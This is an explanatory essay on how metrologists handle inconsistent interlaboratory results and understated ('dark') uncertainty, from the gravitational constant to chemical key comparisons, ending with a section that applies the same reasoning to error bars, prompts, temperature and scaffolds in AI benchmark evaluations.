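Metrologists disagree about how to combine results that fail a consistency check. NIST calls the choice of method "often a contentious topic" among the laboratories in a study. The table shows how much the choice matters for the invented results and for PCB 28. The author calculated all the figures except the last entry, which is from the Consensus Builder.

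| Treatment | Invented results (mg/kg) | PCB 28 (ng/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the inconsistency | 10.30 ± 0.045 | 33.3 ± 0.18 |
| Drop results until the rest agree | 10.15 ± 0.07 | 32.4 ± 0.22 |
| Enlarge every uncertainty by the Birge ratio | 10.30 ± 0.21 | 33.3 ± 0.68 |
| Add a laboratory effect | 10.30 ± 0.21 | 33.6 ± 0.77 |

Cox (2007), in *The evaluation of key comparison data*, proposed basing the reference value on the largest consistent subset, which is the largest group of results that passes the chi-squared test, and leaving out the rest. This makes sense if most laboratories are right and a few have gone wrong. The careful majority then keeps its small uncertainty, and the organiser can name the laboratories that need to look for an error, which is part of the purpose of a key comparison.

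In the invented example, though, the largest consistent subset contains only the two laboratories that reported 10.1 and 10.2. The procedure discards three competent laboratories out of five and reports an uncertainty of 0.07, a third of what the full data support. The two remaining results may be close together only by chance. *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment* (2024) notes more generally that excluding measurements causes dark uncertainty to be underestimated. A tiny change in one result can also move a laboratory in or out of the subset and make the reference value jump.

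Possolo, Koepke and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons*, therefore rule out the method. They would let an organiser exclude a result only for a documented reason related to the measurement. In a comparison of tin in tomato paste, the organisers left out one institute because it had departed from the protocol. In a comparison of radio-frequency power sensors, the organisers had no such reason. They excluded Canada's result, 0.8355, because a statistical rule flagged it as an outlier. The rule took no account of stated uncertainties, and Canada's was the largest, at 0.0130. Its result was only 1.3 of its own uncertainties above the reference value of 0.8184 (author's own calculation), and all eight results pass the Q test easily.

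**Enlarging every uncertainty.** Birge's method multiplies all the stated uncertainties by the same factor, usually the Birge ratio. This increases the uncertainty of the weighted average but doesn't change the average itself. The method is reasonable if the laboratories judged their relative accuracy well but all understated their uncertainties by about the same factor. CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the physical constants, uses it for the gravitational constant, G.

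Enlarging every laboratory's stated uncertainty by the same factor penalizes those that honestly reported a large one. Among 16 measurements of the gravitational constant G, Merkatas and colleagues found four that contributed practically nothing to the average. A laboratory that overlooks a major source of error, and so states a very small uncertainty, keeps its large weight.

The factor also depends partly on the criterion chosen. For the 16 results, Q is 198 on 15 degrees of freedom, which gives a Birge ratio of 3.6. The smallest factor that would make the data pass the Q test is 2.8. CODATA's 2014 rule, which requires every result to lie within two enlarged uncertainties of the average, gives 3.9. Merkatas and colleagues consider that rule too strict, because there is a 53% chance that at least one of 16 fully consistent results will break it.

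Stopping as soon as a test passes has the opposite fault. Dixson and colleagues reanalysed three measurements of a line about 13 nm wide, made by different methods, and estimated a dark uncertainty of 0.5 nm. Adding 0.25 nm to each stated uncertainty by the root-sum-of-squares rule was enough to pass the Q test, but this adds only a quarter of the estimated dark variance.

Toman and Possolo (2009), in *Laboratory Effects Models for Interlaboratory Comparisons*, proposed using the random effects model for key comparisons instead of eliminating outlying laboratories. The model keeps every result and prevents any laboratory from dominating the average merely by stating a tiny uncertainty. When τ is zero, it reduces to the ordinary weighted average, so an organiser who uses it does not have to assume in advance that the results are inconsistent.

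The model's main weakness is that it adds the same dark uncertainty, τ, to every measurement of G, even though some lie close to the consensus and others far from it. Merkatas and colleagues suggest a more elaborate version that sorts the results into overlapping groups, each with its own τ.

The model also makes it harder to single out a bad laboratory. In the invented example, the laboratory that reported 10.9 has an E_n score of 3.4 against the average if the organiser uses only the stated uncertainties, but 0.7 with dark uncertainty included. Koepke and colleagues regard the sharpness of the larger score as illusory, since all five laboratories evidently missed something. But if four of them had agreed to within 0.1, that argument would be much weaker, and it would be fair to blame the fifth.

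In *Bayesian model selection*, Bodnar and Eriksson (2021) compared the two models for enlarging uncertainties by how probable each makes the observed data. For G, the data were more probable under Birge's model. They also report an earlier simulation in which intervals from the random effects model still contained the true value about 95% of the time when Birge's model was correct. When the random effects model was correct, Birge's intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. With few results it is hard to know which model is correct, so the random effects model is the safer default. Birge's method is preferable only where there is evidence that the laboratories all understated their uncertainties by a similar factor.

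A few metrologists would refuse to combine such results. When national institutes compared their measurements of the freezing point of silver, the organisers had to vote on whether to calculate a reference value. Canada's institute objected because the list of failing laboratories depended on how the reference value was calculated. It called the results "a failure to demonstrate compatibility amongst the world's best laboratories". The majority voted for a weighted average, but according to the final report, this value has no physical meaning and serves only as a baseline. Refusing to calculate a value is not much help to users who need one, but it avoids the impression that a statistical model has solved a problem in the laboratory. CCQM, the international committee for chemical key comparisons, takes a middle position. Its guidance tells working groups to consider the statistics and the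 measurement science together instead of following a mechanical procedure.

### Too few laboratories

All of these methods work poorly with few results. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.26 to 1.3 mg/kg, a fivefold range. The DerSimonian-Laird formula treats its estimate of τ as exact, so an interval of two standard uncertainties either side of the average is too narrow. With five laboratories, the multiplier should be about 2.8 rather than 2, which widens the interval from 10.3 ± 0.4 to 10.3 ± 0.6 mg/kg.

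Koepke and colleagues recommend the DerSimonian-Laird method mainly for ten or more laboratories and the Bayesian method for fewer. The Bayesian method accounts for the uncertainty in τ, but with so few laboratories its result depends noticeably on the prior distribution.

The Q test also misses a good deal of dark uncertainty when there are fewer than ten laboratories. Four institutes' results for tin in tomato paste passed the test, with Q at 3.9 on 3 degrees of freedom, but the confidence interval for τ ran from zero to 8.8 mg/kg, eight times the typical stated uncertainty. The data were therefore consistent with both excellent uncertainty budgets and very poor ones. Possolo and colleagues suggest treating results as inconsistent at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%, because overlooking dark uncertainty does more harm than allowing for some that is not there. They also advise organisers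 to look at the interval for τ as well as the test.

Adding laboratories improves both the estimate of τ and the average. If twenty laboratories had the same spread as the five in the example, the standard uncertainty of their average would be 0.10 mg/kg instead of 0.21. The individual offsets would be just as large, but high and low ones would tend to cancel in the average.

### Errors common to every laboratory

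The offsets cancel only if they are independent and centred on zero. Suppose all five laboratories had bought their calibration standard from one supplier, and it was weaker than its label stated, so that every result was 0.5 mg/kg too high. Q, the Birge ratio, τ and every E_n score between laboratories would be the same as if the standard had been correct. With twenty such laboratories, the average would still be 0.5 mg/kg too high, but its stated uncertainty would be smaller.

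Real methods produce such errors. Antibody tests for vitamin D can read persistently high or low, depending on the antibody. Some procedures extract only part of the PCBs from river sediment, and laboratories using the same procedure have the same loss. Dixson and colleagues point out that an estimate of τ is therefore a lower limit on the uncertainty missing from the laboratories' budgets.

To find a shared error, the organisers need a value that does not come from the participants' measurements. In one early key comparison of gases in nitrogen, the coordinating laboratory weighed each gas as it prepared the mixtures, and the organisers used the composition calculated from those weights as the reference value. If all the participants had measured 2% too high, the organisers would have seen the error.

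## How often laboratories understate their uncertainty, and why

A consistency check shows whether one group of laboratories understated its uncertainty. Finding out how common this is requires applying the same check to many groups, including those that agreed. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) did this for about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in chemistry, metrology, nuclear and particle physics, and medicine. Bailey, a physicist at the University of Toronto, included a quantity only if it had at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties. Bailey kept results that their authors later corrected or withdrew, because each had been its authors' best answer at the time.

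For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined standard uncertainty:

z = |x_i − x_j| / √(u_i² + u_j²)

This is twice the absolute value of the E_n score, so a pair with z above 2 fails the usual test. The last column of the table gives the 95th percentile of z across pairs.

| Kind of measurement | z above 2 | z above 5 | 95% of pairs below |
|---|---|---|---|
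| Expected from complete budgets and normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
| Interlaboratory studies of all kinds | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Key comparisons only | 23% | 6.2% | 5.7 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Medical trials | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |

In interlaboratory studies, more than a third of the pairs failed to agree, nearly eight times the expected share. National institutes did better in key comparisons, but nearly a quarter of their pairs disagreed. Most pairs in every row agreed. The medical figures should be read separately, because Bailey calculated most of those uncertainties from the number of patients in each trial, and trials of the same treatment often differ in their patients and methods.

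Earlier and smaller surveys also found too many disagreements. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1986 that 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties lay outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. *Lessons about likelihood functions from nuclear physics* (2007) used particle lifetimes, some measured about twenty times, and also concluded that experimenters tend to underestimate their uncertainties.

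### Routine laboratories and national institutes

Thompson and Ellison compared stated uncertainties with the reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, for a range of analytical methods, using results from both routine analysis and key comparisons. The stated uncertainties were generally well below s_R. A single laboratory may be justified in claiming less than s_R, because it may be better than most. But this can't justify low uncertainties across the whole group, because s_R is the actual spread of the group's results. If the laboratories' uncertainty budgets were complete, the typical stated uncertainty would be about as large as s_R, or larger if the laboratories shared an error.

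Thompson and Ellison's data included 28 key comparisons. In six of them, according to Bailey, the results were more than five times as scattered as the stated uncertainties implied. Those uncertainties therefore accounted for less than 4% of the variance in the results of each of the six comparisons (author's own calculation).

Toman and Possolo designed their laboratory effects model for this situation, which they describe as common. Their example was CCQM-K25, the comparison of PCBs in sediment, where the dark uncertainty for PCB 28 was larger than any institute's stated uncertainty.

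National institutes understate their uncertainty for some kinds of measurement but not others. Bailey looked separately at the six institutes that had contributed the most results on physical standards, those of Germany, Japan, the United States, Britain, Canada and France. When they measured quantities such as length, mass and voltage, about 5% of their pairs had a z above 2, almost exactly the expected share. When they did chemical analyses, such as measuring mercury in salmon or chromium in steel, the share was about 28% (author's own calculations from Bailey's fitted curves).

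General competence can hardly explain that gap, because the same institutes make both kinds of measurement, even if different departments do the work. Bailey credits the good agreement on physical standards to shared methods and regular comparisons. The samples must matter too, because a chemist has to extract the mercury from the salmon before measuring it.

### One method in many laboratories

Laboratories can understate their uncertainty even when they all use the same type of test. In the *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment*, 12 to 16 laboratories in Canada and Australia measured how well filter materials and respirators stop fine salt particles. Dark uncertainty made up most of the total uncertainty in 18 of the 20 tests. For the least efficient material, the 95% interval ran from 10% to 34% of particles stopped. Laboratories that got a low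 result for one layer of a glass-fibre paper usually got low results for two to five layers as well, as one would expect if each laboratory's error were consistent.

These figures overstate how much a proper uncertainty budget would miss, because the researchers compared the spread between laboratories with each laboratory's repeat measurements alone and did not ask for full budgets. Their "dark uncertainty" is therefore closer to s_L, the standard deviation of the laboratory effect. A few laboratories also contributed much of it. In most tests of the flat polypropylene materials, possible outliers increased the dark uncertainty by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

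### Several methods on one object

A transmission electron microscope measured the width of a line on a silicon chip as 12.9 ± 0.3 nm, a scanning electron microscope as 13.4 ± 0.2 nm, and X-ray scattering as 12.6 ± 0.3 nm (all 95% intervals). Dixson and colleagues combined the three measurements with a random effects model and got 13.0 nm, with an uncertainty of 0.8 nm.

An analyst who assumed that the three results were consistent would take the ordinary weighted average, 13.1 ± 0.15 nm, and claim an uncertainty about five times smaller (author's own calculation). None of the three measured widths lies inside that interval. An industry roadmap has set a target of ±0.17 nm for 2028 and advises manufacturers to combine methods to reach it. A manufacturer that wrongly assumed its results were consistent would therefore appear to meet the target with instruments that do not.

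The estimate of dark uncertainty is based on only three results, and its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 nm. The methods may not have caused the disagreement, because different people in different laboratories carried them out. The researchers ruled out one common cause, errors in the length scale, by normalising the results before comparing them.

### The gravitational constant

Physicists have measured the gravitational constant, G, for more than two centuries, and the results still conflict. The 16 modern values that Merkatas and colleagues analysed have a standard deviation 4.2 times their median stated uncertainty. Results can conflict even within one group. In 2018 a Chinese group published values from two methods that differ by 2.7 times their combined uncertainty (author's calculation). The values were 6.674184 and 6.674484 (in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), each with an uncertainty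 of about 0.000078, the smallest anyone had achieved.

Henry Cavendish was more cautious when he measured the density of the Earth in 1797 and 1798. He judged it very unlikely that his answer was wrong by more than a fourteenth, or 7%. His answer implies a value of G within 0.34% of the modern one. Merkatas and colleagues point out that Cavendish based the 7% on the full scatter of his 23 measurements. Many experimenters today would report the standard deviation of the average instead, which is almost five times smaller.

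Since then the worst error in G has fallen only about tenfold, to 0.033%, while the typical stated uncertainty has fallen about 900-fold, from 3.5% to 0.004% (author's own calculation). Part of this difference is luck, because Cavendish's actual error was only a tenth of his standard uncertainty. But modern experimenters have clearly reduced known uncertainties faster than unknown errors.

CODATA had no new measurement of the gravitational constant to add when it revised its recommended value for 2022, according to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024). In April 2026, NIST announced the result of a ten-year attempt to repeat one of the earlier experiments, done at BIPM in France. The experiment uses a torsion balance, in which heavy cylinders attract smaller ones hanging from a thin metal ribbon and make the ribbon twist. To avoid steering the result towards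 the French value, the lead physicist, Stephan Schlamminger, had a colleague subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure and put it off for two years.

NIST's final value was 6.67387, 0.0235% below BIPM's. The abstract of *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) on NIST's website gives a slightly lower value, 6.67366, with a standard uncertainty of 0.00020. BIPM had stated an uncertainty of 0.00016. Either NIST value differs from BIPM's by more than six times the two laboratories' combined uncertainty (author's own calculation).

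NIST used BIPM's own balance, with the same geometry and a few modifications. An error built into the design would have affected both results equally, so it can't explain the difference between them. The cause must be something that changed, such as the modifications, the surroundings or the way people ran the experiment, and neither laboratory's uncertainty budget covers it.

### Very large disagreements

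Laboratories do not seem to all understate their uncertainties by the same factor, so users cannot correct them with a single multiplier. For key comparisons, multiplying by 2.9 would bring 95% of pairs within the usual limit. But 1.6% of the pairs in Bailey's data had a z above 10, and these would still be more than 3.4 combined uncertainties apart after the correction. Gaps that large should be nearly 30 times less common than they were (author's own calculations).

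Statisticians call such data heavy-tailed. Under a normal distribution, a z above 10 is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times less likely than a z above 5, but in the key comparisons it was only four times less likely (author's own calculations). Bailey found that Student's t distribution described the data much better. In that distribution, the probability of exceeding a large z falls roughly as 1/z^ν, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, so a small ν means a heavy tail. The fitted ν was 1.6 for all interlaboratory studies, 1.9 for key comparisons, 2.8 for particle physics and 3.3 for medicine. For the six national institutes measuring physical standards, it was about 10, which is close to normal.

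A t distribution with ν of 2 or less has no finite variance. The standard deviation of such results may never stabilize as more laboratories report, because eventually one result is so far from the rest that it dominates the calculation. Bailey therefore recommends medians and other methods that outliers hardly affect.

The fits also separate typical uncertainties from the worst ones. In nuclear and particle physics, the centre of the distribution was about as wide as it should be, so most of those physicists had judged their uncertainty well, though a minority had missed something large. In the chemical key comparisons, the centre was 1.6 times too wide, so the typical stated uncertainty was also too small.

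Bailey pooled hundreds of quantities, so the combined data can have heavy tails even if the individual comparisons do not. Normal errors would produce the same pattern if the uncertainty that laboratories left out were small in most comparisons and very large in a few. This distinction matters to an organiser choosing a statistical model for one set of results, but it makes little difference to a customer, who cannot tell which sort of comparison a given laboratory would have done badly in.

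### Influences missing from the budget

The most obvious cause of an understated uncertainty is an influence on the measurement that nobody listed. Youden (1961) noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that experimenters often based their estimates of error on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. The scatter of such a series reflects only repeatability.

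Researchers seldom publish the reason for a wrong result, but Bailey collected several cases.

| Measurement | Disagreement | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| G, German national institute, 1996 | 50 standard uncertainties | A plausible but false assumption about an electrostatic component, found after 8 years |
| Avogadro's number, Japanese national laboratory, 1999 | About 9 standard uncertainties | Subtle unevenness in the silicon |
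| Radioactive half-lives, NIST | Known for some years | A ring that positioned the samples had slipped slowly over 35 years |
| PCBs in sediment, German materials institute | Many standard uncertainties | Cross-contamination while preparing samples |
| Planck's constant, NIST | Clearly discordant | Never found, although a new team checked every component |

Experienced staff at leading institutes did all of this work. Some of the causes were mistakes, which no uncertainty budget is supposed to cover, and others were properties of the apparatus or material that a budget could have included if anyone had suspected them. At CERN, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson with a large particle collider did not suspect that current leaking from local railway lines was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field. They noticed only after they had improved their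 monitoring of the field.

Researchers look for hidden errors by changing the conditions of a measurement and checking whether the result changes. A large error usually makes some of these checks disagree, and the team then corrects it or increases the stated uncertainty. The team misses the error if the checks agree by chance, or if none of them changes the condition that causes it. More large errors are therefore published when teams run fewer independent checks.

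Bailey turned this into a model of the heavy tails in which ν is roughly N − 1 + α, where N is the number of independent checks and α describes how quickly possible errors become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, the ν of about 2 in key comparisons corresponds to two independent checks, and the ν of 10 for the six institutes' physical standards corresponds to ten (author's own calculations). Nobody knows α, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a team that has run dozens of checks could plausibly have few independent ones, because all of them share the same people, theory and most of the apparatus.

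### Different readings of the measurand

Two laboratories can both be right and still disagree if they measure different quantities under one name. A line on a chip has a single width only if its cross-section is a rectangle. Real lines are usually closer to a trapezoid, so "width" could mean the distance across the top, across the bottom or some average. Microscopes measure a small part of the line, while scattering methods average over a much larger area, on the assumption that the shape is the same throughout. Dixson and colleagues say that participants in comparisons between national institutes try to agree on a definition and correct their results to match it. A laboratory that never considers other readings of the definition will leave this definitional uncertainty out of its budget.

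The filtration study had a similar difficulty. Most of its instruments measured the light scattered by the particles, which closely tracks their mass, but some counted the particles. The organisers told laboratories with counters to convert their results to the equivalent mass. For the glass-fibre paper, the converted results still tended to be lower than the others. The researchers could not tell whether the conversion or the checking of the light-scattering instruments caused the difference.

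In Bailey's medical data, the largest inconsistency was in how often children had a fever after two types of whooping cough vaccine. The studies covered different populations and defined and reported minor reactions differently. More careful measurement within each study would not have made such results agree.

### Errors in a shared model

A laboratory rarely observes the measurand directly. It calculates a value from a signal using a model, and an error in the model affects everyone who uses it. To measure the width of a line with an electron microscope, for instance, a laboratory needs a model of how the electron signal depends on the shape of the surface. Comparing laboratories that use the same model would not reveal an error in it, but comparing their results with those from X-ray scattering, which relies on different physics, might.

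Several measurements of G depended on how a thin fibre twists. CODATA later corrected two of the 16 results, first published in 1982 and 1999, because real fibres do not behave as perfect springs. A shared model can also be a theoretical calculation. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, moved by 6.5 standard uncertainties between 2006 and 2010 because of a mistake in a long calculation of this kind.

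The NIST and BIPM measurements of G may also contain a shared error. Both laboratories used the balance to measure G in two ways, from how far the ribbon twisted and from the voltage needed to stop it twisting. The first method gave the higher value in both laboratories, according to *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026), but BIPM's difference was 106 ± 104 parts per million, which could easily be due to chance. Any shared error would be in addition to the unexplained difference between the two laboratories.

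### Judgement and incentives

Much of an uncertainty budget depends on judgement about which influences to include, how large they might be and when to stop looking. Dixson and colleagues list variation between people as a separate cause of dark uncertainty, partly because some people are more overconfident than others and partly because implicit assumptions are hard for a reviewer to detect.

Researchers also have reasons to prefer a small uncertainty. Physicists tend to repeat a measurement only if they expect to improve on earlier ones. In Bailey's data, the typical new measurement reduced the uncertainty of the best previous one by a factor of 2 for nuclear quantities and 1.8 for fundamental constants. A team that adds a generous allowance for unknown errors may be unable to claim an improvement, and its result may lose most of its influence on the accepted value in the usual weighted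 average.

No one has directly tested how much these incentives matter. If they made physicists generally overconfident, typical uncertainties in physics would be too small, but Bailey found that they were about right or slightly too large. He suggests that physicists may overstate their ordinary uncertainties, or that their results may cluster because they share methods or expect to agree with earlier values. Physics results published close together in time agree better than results published far apart, which supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the good fit for typical results is only weak evidence of how well physicists judge their uncertainty.

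Key comparisons give institutes an incentive not to understate their uncertainty, because a small stated uncertainty makes failure more likely, and failures are public. That may be one reason key comparisons do better than interlaboratory studies in general, although their participants are also more skilled.

Laboratories should not necessarily all state larger uncertainties. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, asks whether an evaluation of uncertainty should favour safety over precision, and suggests that science achieves accuracy gradually by correcting errors. A generous uncertainty rarely proves wrong, but it can hide a disagreement that would have helped someone find an error. The German institute spent eight years looking for the mistake in its measurement of G because the result was 50 standard uncertainties out. If the institute had claimed an uncertainty 50 times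 as large, the result would have been only one standard uncertainty out, and it would have had no discrepancy to explain.

That argument suits researchers better than customers, who need an interval that contains the true value now. For the kilogram, metrologists have found a way to serve both. Since 2019, any sufficiently skilled institute has been able to realise the kilogram from a fixed value of Planck's constant, but the institutes' results do not yet agree well enough. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) explains that they therefore base everyday mass measurements on a consensus value with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg. Ten institutes took part in the latest comparison, which lowered the consensus value by 5 µg, well within that uncertainty. Each institute can still state its own smaller uncertainty and investigate why its result differs from the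 others.

### Whether inconsistent studies get more attention

The best-known examples are probably worse than average, because people who want to demonstrate a statistical model for inconsistent results choose data that show inconsistency. This applies to the PCBs in sediment, the linewidths and above all G. Excluding G from the fundamental constants in Bailey's survey makes the tail much lighter, raising ν from 1.8 to 3.2. These cases show how large dark uncertainty can be, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs.

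The survey of interlaboratory studies is much less open to this objection. Participants report without knowing the expected value or one another's results, and an institute in a key comparison generally cannot withdraw its result afterwards. If journals' preference for surprising results were causing the disagreement, the disagreement should be worse among separately published measurements than in interlaboratory studies. But Bailey found more disagreement in interlaboratory studies, where 35% of pairs differed by more than twice their combined uncertainty, compared with 16% in nuclear and particle physics.

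Selective publication also cannot explain why very large disagreements are so common. If errors were normally distributed and uncertainty budgets were complete, fewer than one pair in a million would have a z above 5. In key comparisons, 6.2% of published pairs do. Selection could produce that share only if all but about one in 100,000 of the other pairs went unpublished (author's own calculation).

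Some selection works in the opposite direction, hiding disagreements and making laboratories look better than they are. Researchers who get a surprising result usually look for a mistake before they publish, and referees question surprising results harder. Bailey mentions a key comparison whose organisers left one quantity out of the published results because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results".

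The objection still holds in a weaker form, because Bailey's interlaboratory studies came from a wide range of sources but were not a random sample. Organisers may be more likely to set up a comparison where they expect trouble, so the true share of failing pairs could be well below 35%. But it would have to be below 5% for the stated uncertainties to be adequate, and none of the evidence suggests it is that low for chemical measurements.

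### Laboratories that agreed

The six national institutes' measurements of physical standards are the best example of agreement, because they cover 156 quantities. Measurements of the properties of stable particles made since 2000 come fairly close, with ν at 7.6. More than a third of these came from two very similar experiments, which might have agreed because they shared errors, but the rest had nearly as light a tail.

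In the filtration study, 12 laboratories agreed on one type of respirator about as well as expected from the spread in their own repeat measurements. Dark uncertainty was larger in the second round, which involved 15 laboratories, mainly because a few of them got repeatable results that were far from everyone else's.

Results may also agree only because their stated uncertainties are large. Earlier comparisons of linewidth methods, on wider lines, appeared consistent. Dixson and colleagues explain that the uncertainties in those studies were large enough to hide any dark uncertainty. As the methods improved and the stated uncertainties shrank, errors in the underlying models became relatively more important, and the disagreement became detectable.

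Bailey warns that consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy. In a well-known example, measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 km/s below the one physicists accept today, so a correct result would have looked like an outlier at the time.

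## What the error bar on an AI evaluation leaves out

AI evaluators face much the same problem as laboratories. An evaluator, which may be a government institute, an independent group or the model's developer, gives a model a set of tasks and reports the share it completed correctly. Many evaluators now publish an error bar with this score, but the usual one is not based on an uncertainty budget and allows only for the choice of questions and randomness in the model's answers.

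Most laboratory terms have a counterpart in AI evaluation:

| Laboratory measurement | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Sample | The model |
| Method | The benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and all the settings used to run it |
| Laboratory | The evaluator |
| Replicate | Another run with the same tasks and settings |
| Laboratory effect | The amount by which one evaluator's setup makes scores consistently high or low |
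| Stated uncertainty | The standard error behind the error bar |

The measurand is harder to match, because evaluators often name only a model and a benchmark and leave the conditions open.

### What the usual error bar covers

Current practice largely follows Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole population. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error is

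SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the fraction of correct answers and n is the number of questions. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used benchmark, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For a model that scores 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or 3.0 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 71% to 83% (author's own calculation).

The formula assumes the questions are independent. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. For a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

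The formula already includes random variation in the answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part for the choice of questions and a part for this randomness. Asking each question K times divides the second part by K but leaves the first unchanged. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Randomness then contributes two thirds of the variance, so repetition can remove at most that much.

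The split matters when two evaluators compare results, because they normally use the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers both scores together, like a faulty calibration standard that every laboratory shares, so it cannot make the evaluators disagree. Suppose two evaluators each ask the same 198 questions, of the kind in Miller's example, ten times. Each would state a standard error of 2.2 points, so chance would seem able to explain a gap of up to 6.3 points. But randomness in the model's answers gives each score a standard error of only 0.9 points, and with identical settings the two scores should differ by more than 2.6 points only about one time in twenty (author's own calculations). A gap of 5 points would therefore be good evidence that the evaluators' setups differed, even though the stated standard errors would seem to allow it.

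NIST's *New Report*, which announced a guide to evaluation statistics in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar ones. The usual formula gives intervals that suit generalized accuracy but are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

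NIST also demonstrates a mixed model, which is related to the random effects model. It estimates the difficulty of each question and usually gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions. Using results from 22 language models, NIST found that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for them. However, the random effects in that analysis represent differences between questions, not between evaluators.

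Official guidance now recommends error bars. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, which recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. So does *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. *Best Practice* also tells evaluators to record the prompt, the provider and other settings. This record lets others repeat the test, but it does not widen the error bar.

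### Prompt, temperature and repeated runs

Evaluators who use the same benchmark often run it differently. Epoch AI, an independent research group, compared four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond and found that each worded the instructions in its own way. The packages' default temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its next word, were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

In December 2025 Epoch AI reported testing gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and runs with the same settings varied by about as much.

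This is weak evidence that the settings don't matter. Two independent scores near 77% on 198 questions must differ by about 8 points to be significant by the usual formula (author's own calculation), so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points. Miller recommends comparing two sets of answers question by question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. If the two sets have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them this way halves the variance of the difference (author's own calculation).

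*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on cybersecurity tasks, which government institutes ran during a joint exercise in 2025. Two open models attempted 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each puzzle. The institutes changed one setting at a time. Adding instructions about reasoning had no significant effect on the success rate. Neither did removing one of the models' programming tools, perhaps because the remaining tool could do much of the same work.

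Temperature affected only one of the models, whose success rate fell above 0.85. The other model had extra settings that stopped it choosing very unlikely words, which may be why its success rate didn't fall. An evaluator who used a temperature of 1.15 would have understated the first model's ability and measured the other's about right.

Lowering the temperature makes results more repeatable, but it also changes what the score estimates. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions, in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions from one third to 1. At a temperature of 1, its expected score is 67%. At 0, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question right on which its chance was above one half, and the same model's score on the same questions rises to 75%.

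Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the scatter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, using three models and two setups. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of 0. This scatter between runs is the counterpart of repeatability. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.8 gives a repeatability limit of 4.2 points (author's own calculation), so an improvement of 2 or 3 points between single runs may be due to chance.

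That scatter still fits inside the usual error bar. For 500 problems, the formula gives a standard error of up to 2.2 points, which allows for both rerun noise and the choice of problems. An evaluator who reports it has accounted reasonably well for variation between reruns. The larger effects come from settings that stay the same from one run to the next.

### The scaffold

For tasks that take many steps, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it prompts and tools and runs it in a loop. For instance, the scaffold determines whether the model can search a set of files directly or must open them one by one.

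According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. Those differences are about five and seven times the largest standard error the usual formula can give for 500 problems (author's own calculation). They are the largest differences among the scaffolds compared, so two evaluators choosing scaffolds independently would often differ by less. But an evaluator normally uses one scaffold throughout, and more runs with it will not reveal how much a different one would change the score.

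The scaffold's effect also depends on the model. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a company's copy of a public leaderboard, lists results for two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% with the first scaffold and 65.8% with the second. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.6% and 65.8%. The older model therefore leads by 8 points with the first scaffold but ties with the newer one on the second.

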